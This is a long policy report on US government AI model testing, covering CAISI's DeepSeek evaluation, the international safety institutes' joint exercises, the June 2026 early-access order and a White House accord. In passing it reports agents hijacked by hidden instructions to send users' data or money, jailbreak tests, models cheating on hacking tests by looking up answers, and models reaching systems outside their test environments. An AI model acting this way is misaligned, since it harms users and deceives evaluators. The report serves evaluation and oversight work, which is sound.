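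Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, who track open models in the newsletter *Interconnects*, made the most precise technical objection. Their *Latest open artifacts (#15)* (2025) found CAISI's scores for DeepSeek close to the company's own on several knowledge tests but far too low on SWE-bench Verified. They blamed a weak harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, which they consider as important to the result as the model itself. The tests of o1 had the same problem. If CAISI used the same harness for every model, it would have lowered the American scores too, so the objection casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the ranking. Still, software engineering was one of the two fields in which CAISI reported the widest gap.

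Lambert and Brand also got very different figures for downloads of each developer's models. CAISI had reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Download counts depend on which models an analyst includes and whether they remove implausible spikes, so they are a poor measure of how many people use a model.

Eric Hartford, a developer of uncensored open models, responded much more angrily in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calling the evaluation a political "hit piece" that offered no evidence of backdoors or spying. Hartford pointed out that using DeepSeek's app sends data to China but running the weights on your own computer does not, and said CAISI's national security warnings blurred the two. Hartford also objected that outsiders cannot repeat tests on private benchmarks, and that CAISI never checked whether American models repeat American political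 narratives.

Hartford was wrong that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since gpt-oss was one. Hartford also wrote that the cost finding was per token, the small unit of text by which companies charge, but CAISI had compared the cost of reaching similar performance. Private benchmarks, which UK AISI had also used in 2024, can legitimately guard against memorized answers. The criticism about backdoors is stronger. Looking for them was one of CAISI's new duties, but the findings NIST announced are about weaknesses that any attacker could exploit and include no hidden function planted by DeepSeek. Meinhardt and colleagues wrote in December that there was no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors in advanced AI systems. A test of political bias that looks only for the other country's propaganda also cannot show which country's models are more biased overall.

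Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, quickly cited the results, telling Axios that the report should help a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The hijacking results support keeping these models out of agents that handle official email or passwords. They give less reason to worry about an analyst who uses a local copy to summarize documents.

### A new label or a new purpose

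Observers disagreed from the start about how much the renaming meant. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie, speaking for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao saw a change of emphasis in June but was more critical in a July article, which described a pivot from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all" (Carvao, 2025).

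MacKenzie's reading fits the technical work well. CAISI's evaluators used Cybench in 2025, as US AISI had in 2024, and still tested whether jailbreaks worked. They also kept publishing findings that were awkward for American companies. A NIST technical post on agents that cheat in tests lists three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge by finding the answer online, one in which OpenAI's o3 did, and none for the DeepSeek models. CAISI also continued to cooperate with Britain, although the joint test it ran with UK AISI in July 2026 was of a Chinese model, Kimi K3.

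Carvao's reading better explains what the center chose to test and what officials did with the results. The two joint reports of 2024 publicly described the abilities and weaknesses of new American models within weeks of their release. The DeepSeek evaluation measured a foreign rival against American models and found that it fell short, and the commerce secretary presented this as proof that "American AI dominates". Both kinds of work are useful to a government, but someone deciding whether to trust the next version of GPT or Claude learned much less from the DeepSeek evaluation.

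The new duties also created a credibility problem, because a center charged with promoting American technology has an interest in finding it better. CAISI's later work on DeepSeek is somewhat reassuring. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, it committed to the overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them to suit the outcome. NIST reported that the model was about eight months behind the frontier but cost less than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, the reverse of the 2025 finding on price.

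## The US in the international network of institutes

CAISI inherited from US AISI both a testing program and a place in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The outgoing Biden administration had launched the Network with nine partners in November 2024, with US AISI as its first chair. A year later, Britain was coordinating the Network, which had dropped "safety" from its name. The United States stayed a member and influenced the Network's written guidance, but according to the published reports, it ran models in only the first of the three joint tests.

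### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network grew out of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where governments released the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that it and US AISI would help launch a global scientific network. The Commerce and State departments hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco on November 20 and 21, 2024.

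NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch (2024) names the ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU takes part through the European Commission's AI Office.

According to TIME, Commerce Secretary Raimondo told the meeting that "advancing as quickly as possible, just because we can" without thinking of the consequences was not smart. Vice President Vance argued almost the opposite in Paris less than three months later. But the Biden administration also had commercial reasons for building the Network. NIST's fact sheet lists avoiding "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation" as one of the Network's aims. Lutnick's later instruction to oppose burdensome foreign rules expressed the same concern more bluntly.

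At the launch, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning images, audio and text made with AI. The research was meant to help prevent harms such as fraud and fake sexual images. The US pledged $3.8 million of this through USAID, its foreign aid agency. The members also agreed on six qualities that risk assessments of AI systems should have, such as being transparent and reproducible.

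### What the members promised each other

In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. They planned to work toward common best practices for testing. This work "may include" joint exercises and sharing the results of members' domestic tests, "as appropriate".

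That wording let each member decide what to share. The statement does not require anyone to test a particular model, and it does not mention access to unreleased models. The Network is a forum where technical staff compare methods. It has no power over developers, who do not need its approval to release a model.

### The pilot exercise, November 2024

US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore's institute led the first joint exercise and finished it just before the San Francisco meeting. They wanted to find out whether three teams testing the same model would get the same results. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could already download, on three public benchmarks. According to the pilot report of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones. This hardly mattered for comparing the three teams' results.

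The American, British and Singaporean teams at first got different scores for the same model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Singapore measured 89.9% accuracy, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples before each question, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long they let the model reason. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. If the teams had been testing three different models, readers could easily have mistaken the original gap for a difference in ability.

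On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether a model invents answers, the model scored 82.7 in the US team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's, on a scale that combines precision and completeness. No team had made a mistake; the scores differed because the US team had spent more time refining its prompt and had asked the model to reason step by step. The British figure shows roughly how the model performs with basic instructions, and the American figure shows how well it can perform with careful ones. A government worried about skilled attackers needs the higher figure, while a company deploying a model for ordinary staff may learn more from the lower one.

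US AISI alone ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were in English for every language, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap. The institutes concluded that native speakers should help design such tests, and the next exercise followed that advice.

### Ten languages, February 2025

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, whose results came out on February 10, 2025, the opening day of the Paris summit. The larger part of the exercise tested safeguards. The institutes took about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, and translated them into nine other languages, including French, Japanese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore then ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's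 Gemma 2. Another language model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked the grades.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, but results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In some languages, including Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. For the reported results, the institutes ran the tests only once in each language and had few people to check the answers, so small differences between languages mean little.

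Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the automated grader disagreed with the human reviewers in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, compared with 15.0% in Telugu, for which little training text exists. Evaluators therefore can't assume that automated grading works in a language just because it is widely used.

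For the other part, on hacking, UK AISI tested Mistral Large on Cybench and on a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time the institutes agreed on their prompts beforehand and all used UK AISI's open-source Inspect software, which saved much of the work of reconciling results that had slowed the pilot.

The United States had only a small role in the tests by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Network's summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), credits it with input and analysis on the hacking tests, alongside Australia, Singapore and the European Commission. Vij and colleagues do not list it among the participants in the language tests. The change of president alone does not explain this small role. Trump had been in office for three weeks when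 the results came out, and in November 2024, under Biden, the Network had already planned a larger exercise for the Paris summit.

### Agents, July 2025

The third exercise, published on July 17, 2025, was the largest and tested AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, which are all the network's members except the United States.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages. The agents were two unnamed models, one open-weight and one closed. Each could use simulated tools, for example to read a file or send an email. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but exposed the agent to hijacking by hidden instructions to send the user's data or money to a stranger. A third kind carried a risk that the user had not noticed. In one of these, the user asked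 the agent to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

The agents did poorly. In English they passed about 40% of the tasks, slightly more than in other languages overall. The best result for any single language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The highest rates in the February exercise, which used ordinary conversation, reached about 99%, but the comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and tasks.

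Agents could also fail a task without doing anything dangerous. Under the scoring rules in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent failed if it refused an innocent request or, in tasks with an unnoticed risk, if it could not work the tools. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence, and the agents did not necessarily behave harmfully in all of the 60% of English tasks they failed.

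Automated graders were less reliable here than in February. The two models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. The participants concluded that evaluators need to examine an agent's whole course of action, because the agent may reason or act unsafely even when the outcome is harmless.

In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, and changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, barely increased the number of successes. Raising the randomness of the output made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. The models also ran into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate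 what they could do.

| Exercise | Models | Subject | Members that ran models | US role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Math, reading, questions in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore | Joint leader |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Singapore, UK, Japan, Australia | Input on the hacking analysis |
| July 2025 | Unnamed open and closed models | Agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking | Singapore, UK, Australia, France, South Korea, EU | None |

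No one has published an explanation for the American absence. Lutnick had renamed the US center and given it new duties only six weeks before the results came out, so the preparations overlapped with the administration's review of Biden's AI policy. A small staff waiting for new instructions might well have stayed out of an optional project. However, the United States had not withdrawn from the Network. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among the members that met in Vancouver that July, when the Network released the findings.

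In November 2026, Adan and colleagues could find no joint exercise that the Network had published since. Smaller groups have continued to test together. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up the third exercise by testing how agents leak data during ordinary use, without an attacker. The United States and Britain tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026.

### Who controls a joint test

Adan and colleagues used the reports on all three exercises to record what each member had done. Britain and Singapore led part of every exercise and ran models each time. The United States led once and ran models once. Canada and Kenya never ran a model, according to the reports.

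For the third joint exercise, Kenyan staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, dangers familiar in Kenya. But Singapore ran the tasks on its own system and supplied the instructions for grading them. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyans were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the grading tools. Adan and colleagues conclude that a country can contribute a good deal to a joint test without gaining the ability to repeat it.

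The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is limited. The reports may cover the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and they don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models but couldn't, or preferred not to. Canada is a rich country, so money alone doesn't explain the pattern.

### Access to unreleased models

There is no public evidence that the Network has ever given its members access to an unreleased model. The first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so the institutes did not need a developer's permission. The third included closed models whose names the participants withheld. Seah and colleagues describe those models partly by their developers' claims about language support, which suggests the models were already on the market, but outsiders can't confirm this without the names.

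Britain and the United States obtained early access to Claude and o1 through arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI that were separate from the Network. A member without such an arrangement gets methods, software, translations and colleagues to consult. These help it test a model but not obtain one. The US government could therefore restrict foreign access to American models without breaking any promise to the Network.

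### Three technology agreements

In September and October 2025, the Trump administration signed separate "Technology Prosperity Deals" with Britain, Japan and South Korea, all members of the Network. The deals, which are not legally binding, cover many fields, including quantum computing, and each has a passage on CAISI's work with its counterpart in that country.

The United States and Britain signed the first agreement at Chequers on September 18, during President Trump's visit. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the two governments say they intend to advance the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The institutes would work on best practices in metrology, the science of measurement, and on standards for AI models. They would also exchange staff and try to improve understanding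 of what the most advanced models can do.

The memorandum signed by Raimondo and Donelan in April 2024 included a plan for at least one joint test. The 2025 text has no such plan, but it leaves existing agreements unchanged, so it did not cancel the memorandum.

The British deal would take effect "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal, an unusual condition that tied cooperation on AI to trade talks. Whether or not the two governments met that condition, CAISI and UK AISI kept working together. They wrote a joint paper on analyzing the logs of AI tests, and then tested Kimi K3.

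Japan signed its memorandum with the United States on October 28. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) calls for "advancing and refocusing" the partnership between CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute. Like the British text, it mentions metrology, standards and a better understanding of advanced models. It also includes the use of AI in particular industries, to encourage adoption, but does not mention staff exchanges. The memorandum took effect once both sides had signed, with no condition about trade. Less is public about the results of the passage on the two institutes.

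South Korea signed its Technology Prosperity Deal in the same week. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) describes the aim as "refocusing" the Japanese and South Korean institutes' partnerships with CAISI on "metrology and standards innovation". South Korea and the United States later agreed to set up a working group to carry out their deal, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal*.

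The surrounding passages help explain what "refocusing" meant. All three deals promote exports of AI technology, from chips to models. The Japanese one also calls for rigorous enforcement of "existing protection measures" for sensitive technology. Common measurement standards make it easier to sell a model in several countries, so cooperating on them suited an administration that wanted allies to buy American AI. A joint test that exposed weaknesses in a new American model would have been less welcome, and neither the British nor the Japanese text provides for one.

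### San Diego and the new name

CAISI hosted the Network's next meeting in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. At the meeting, members confirmed the Network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which attributes the change to the Network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development.

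The official accounts do not record who proposed the new name or why Britain took the role. American pressure could plausibly explain the name, since Lutnick had removed "safety" from the US center's title in June. But Britain had dropped the word from its institute's name even earlier, and the institutes of Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea kept it. The new name therefore matched the preference of the two members best known for testing frontier models rather than the majority's preference.

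It also described the Network's work fairly well. All three exercises had been mainly about method, and the participants had warned against treating the results as verdicts on the models. The more important loss was in the Network's stated purpose, which in 2024 had been to help governments understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI. After San Diego the members spoke mostly of measurement, trust and adoption.

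In February 2026 the Network published the points on which its members agreed, including that evaluators should define their aims before they begin, report their methods so that others can repeat the test, state how uncertain the results are, and take account of different languages and cultures. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists matters still unsettled. One is how much evaluators should reveal about a dangerous ability, since full details help other testers but may also help people who want to misuse the model. Another is whether every test should start from a theory of how the ability could lead to real harm. The members planned to meet again at that month's AI Impact Summit in India.

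### The best-practice document

The Network completed its first full guidance in July 2026, when it met in Seoul alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which uses the Network's new initials, is a 20-page guide for outside evaluators who test language models with existing benchmarks and automated grading.

Much of its advice addresses problems that came up in the joint exercises. Evaluators should check automated grades against human judgment, begin with small trial runs, keep complete logs, and record whether a model's safeguards were on or off. They should also divide the test questions into three separate sets: a handful for first experiments, roughly 70 to 80% for improving the prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. If evaluators refine their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will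 overstate the model's ability. The document calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field.

The guide covers only a small part of what a pre-deployment test involves. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests that need experts, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It mostly leaves agents to other publications, and it does not discuss how to interpret results. UK AISI and CAISI rely on several of the omitted methods when they examine a frontier model. The guide will be more useful to a new institute or a private testing company starting with simpler benchmarks.

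### What the United States still contributes

The guide shows clear American influence. The Network built it on existing publications, "most notably" NIST's draft guide to automated benchmark tests, and refers readers to that draft throughout. It also cites NIST's work on models that cheat in tests, and CAISI's joint paper with UK AISI on analyzing logs. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI said that the agreement reached at the San Diego meeting, which preceded the guide, reflected many of its own efforts, including the draft.

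The United States attended the Vancouver meeting in July 2025 and hosted the San Diego meeting that December, but its attendance after that is unclear. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still includes it as a member but does not list who attended the Seoul meeting. It also presents three essays by members on the open questions from February, none of them from CAISI. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to do first when money and time are short.

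The US government offered money and leadership at the Network's launch in 2024. Its memoranda with Britain and Japan expressly commit no funds. In February 2026, CAISI promised to stay active in the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for high-quality measurement. It described its participation as a way to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

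This evidence suggests that the United States changed its role in the Network rather than withdrawing. US AISI had helped to run a shared test, while CAISI concentrated on getting American methods into shared guidance. This is a sensible use of a small staff, and it fits Lutnick's instruction to secure American dominance of international standards. Other members benefit too, since NIST's methods are detailed and public. But they have lost a partner in running tests, and it was by running tests that the pilot's three teams discovered they were measuring the same model differently. The Network now plans more guidance, particularly on agents, but the United States did not join its only joint exercise on agents.

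## The June 2026 executive order on early access to models

In the spring of 2026, while the Network was working on its benchmark guidance, officials in Washington had to decide how to respond to an American model that could find and exploit serious flaws in much of the world's software. Their main response was an executive order, which President Trump signed on June 2. It invites developers to give US agencies up to 30 days with such models before other trusted partners receive them. The order does not mention foreign testers, but its timetable affects them.

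### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7 and withheld it from general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. Mythos also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

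Anthropic offered Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. These organizations were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic said it was also discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials.

By the end of April the government was trying to influence who else could use Mythos. Anthropic wanted to expand access from about 50 organizations to about 120, and the White House told the company it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials feared misuse, and a small group of unauthorized users had already got into Mythos on the day of the announcement. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power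 to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own use of the model, which the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using.

No published rule gave the White House a say in which customers Anthropic served. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, called the arrangement "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good at hacking as Anthropic's model in tests by OpenAI and UK AISI, yet the government did not look as closely at OpenAI's plans to widen access. An executive order could at least apply the same rules to all developers.

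### The order Trump did not sign

Officials spent weeks negotiating the text. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for new medicines, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep its lead in testing models, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job for themselves. CAISI's weakness, according to Kahn, was that its experts did not necessarily have the classified information or advanced hacking skills available elsewhere in the government.

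The draft order let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they supported it. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 in front of technology executives, some of whom were already traveling to Washington when he called off the signing.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks had all spoken to Trump in the preceding day, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks had stepped down as the president's AI adviser in March but still had influence. He reportedly argued that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system in practice and slow releases, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump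 Cold Feet* printed the draft and cites a less flattering explanation from Politico, that the top chief executives could not come to the ceremony.

The draft already ruled out mandatory licensing, in the same words as the final order. Sacks therefore objected mainly to what he expected later officials to do with the scheme, and no wording in an executive order could bind a later president.

Many of Trump's supporters wanted more testing. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other conservatives had signed a letter urging the president to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79% favored government testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security.

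### What section 3 provides

Trump signed the revised order privately twelve days later. Most of it concerns defending government networks and creating a Treasury-led "clearinghouse" in which agencies and companies would coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Section 3 deals with access to new models.

The order put three officials in charge: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They had 60 days to set up the scheme. They had to consult the president's science adviser, the Commerce Secretary (acting through the director of NIST) and the White House chief of staff (acting through the National Cyber Director, who heads ONCD, the White House office that coordinates US cybersecurity policy). The order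 did not name CAISI, and the Commerce Department, which had run the government's model testing since 2024, became one of several advisers to the new scheme.

Their first task was to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking ability, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme, although CAISI might still test it under its own agreements.

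The NSA director makes the "determination" after consulting several other officials. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this means setting the general threshold or deciding whether each model meets it. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, reads it as covering individual models and warns that developers will have little ability to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and the order sets no standard.

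Setting the threshold for review will be difficult. *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of essays by Ferren and Vinh Nguyen for the Council on Foreign Relations, discusses the problem at length. Nguyen points out that a model may look unremarkable on its own and become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software. CAISI's critics had made a similar complaint about its DeepSeek scores. If the threshold is too high, dangerous models will escape review, and if it is too low, the government's few qualified evaluators will have more models than they can examine.

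A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer can then work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", although press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. The public may wait much longer, because the order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government only a week of access would still be within the order's terms.

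The order does not define a trusted partner, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out. It gives only the purpose of early access, which is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities. It also has no procedure for settling disagreements over partners, such as the Mythos dispute, in which the White House objected to the additional customers Anthropic had picked.

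Section 3 states that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This limits only what agencies can do under that section. Section 5 expressly preserves the authority that agencies hold by law, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls, as it did against two Anthropic models on June 12.

### From 90 days to 30

The signed order differs from the May draft in two notable ways, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump's staff added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the three leaders must consult; the draft had named only the director of NIST. They also cut the government's period of access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President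 Vance, called the cut "a minor win" for the industry and concluded that Sacks had delayed the order without changing much of it.

The main argument for the shorter period was competition. A developer that held back a new model for 90 days could lose its whole lead to a rival that did not, and American companies feared losing ground to Chinese ones in the same way. OpenAI, for example, had a model with nearly the same hacking ability as Mythos within about six weeks of Anthropic's announcement. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, interprets 30 days as a likely compromise between officials worried about security and officials who sympathized with the industry.

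The shorter period leaves less time for testing and repairs. Raul Brens Jr., one of ten experts in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), noted that the government had needed about two months to organize a response to Mythos, and asked whether 30 days would be enough for institutions that already move slowly. Matthew Ferren argues in an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations that finding flaws is often the easy part, while school districts and water plants struggle to install fixes at all. Even 90 days would not have solved that more basic problem. A month is probably enough to measure how dangerous a model is at hacking, since evaluators can prepare their tasks in advance, but it is too short to repair most of the flaws the model finds.

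### Foreign institutes

The order does not mention allied governments, UK AISI or the Network. In May, before Trump signed it, an industry source told Axios it was unclear whether giving the US government a model for up to 90 days would prevent a company from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests. The final text shortened the period but did not resolve the question.

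A foreign institute's access under the order depends on whether it counts as a trusted partner. If it does, it gets access after the US government, which also helps decide whether it gets access at all. The word "other" in "other trusted partners" shows this sequence, because it treats the US government as the first partner. If it does not, section 3 has no rule for it. A company could then argue that it was free to give UK AISI a model on the same day as the NSA, under its separate agreement with the British. Section 3's nondisclosure requirements do not obviously prevent this, since they apply to the government's access and not to the developer's dealings with others.

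Some readers abroad saw priority for the US government as the order's main purpose. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, from the German technology publisher heise online, describes an attempt to secure exclusive first use for the government. The order does not forbid parallel testing, so "exclusive" is too strong. But a company that wanted good relations with Washington had reason to read the order that way, especially after the reported White House request in September about British testers.

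The scheme measures the hacking ability of unreleased models, which also makes sharing harder. Jen Roberts, another of the Atlantic Council's experts, expects these measurements to give the US government an intelligence advantage that shapes its offensive and defensive plans. A government that values the tests for this reason will be reluctant to let others run them at the same time. Will LaRivee, writing in the same collection, sees a "narrow but real" opening for cooperation with other countries through common benchmarks and coordinated reporting of flaws. But the order's benchmark is classified, so the US could share it only with governments it trusts with its secrets.

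### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their August 1 deadline. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

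Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. But according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, they and Meta had still not seen the details of the final version on August 4, just before officials briefed the industry. Semafor's sources expected the final version to resemble the evaluations already under way.

Secrecy about the threshold is easy to defend, because developers or foreign governments that knew exactly which hacking tasks triggered a review could train a model to stay just below the line or learn what the NSA considers dangerous. This does not explain why the rest is secret. Section 3 classifies the benchmarking process, not the framework, and details such as how long a review takes or how a company applies reveal nothing about hacking. According to tportal's Croatian report *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg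 AI-ja*, an official nevertheless told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish even the unclassified parts.

By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that secrecy favored the large companies, which had read the rules, over open-source developers, most of whom had not. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found no indication of when the White House might release the framework. Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it. Altman called the process "productive" and said that close work with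 the institutes in the US, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved.

There is no public sign that the White House has released any part of the framework since then. Outsiders therefore cannot check how it defines a trusted partner or whether it addresses foreign institutes. CAISI had meanwhile stopped publishing its own test reports, so the public was learning less about government testing while more agencies were becoming involved in it.

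### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the US center, did not sign. Unlike the August framework, the two-page accord is public; Trump published it on social media the same day.

The accord sets out four layers of controls, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

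1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The monitoring covers hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and the company makes sure that its models do not break into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
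3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and oversees the repairs.

Recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI prompted the passage about breaking into other systems. All three companies had reported incidents in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments.

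| | Early access under the June order | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A model's hacking ability | A company's controls over its models |
| Examiner | US agencies | An internal team and an auditor that the company hires |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | Throughout training and deployment |
| Dangers | Hacking | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models acting in unintended ways |
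| Main recipient of findings | The US government | A committee of the company's board |

The accord covers more dangers than the June order and continues to apply after a model's release, when many problems first appear. It is also more thorough in one respect, because an auditor with access to a company's monitoring could discover that an alarm does not work, which a month of hacking tests would never reveal.

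The accord is a weak substitute for government testing. Kumari observes in *US AI accord* that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass audits of very different difficulty. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. A government evaluator does not depend on the company for its fee, and it can compare several companies' models on the same tasks and use classified knowledge of real attackers.

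Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more guarded at the White House that day, saying that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion".

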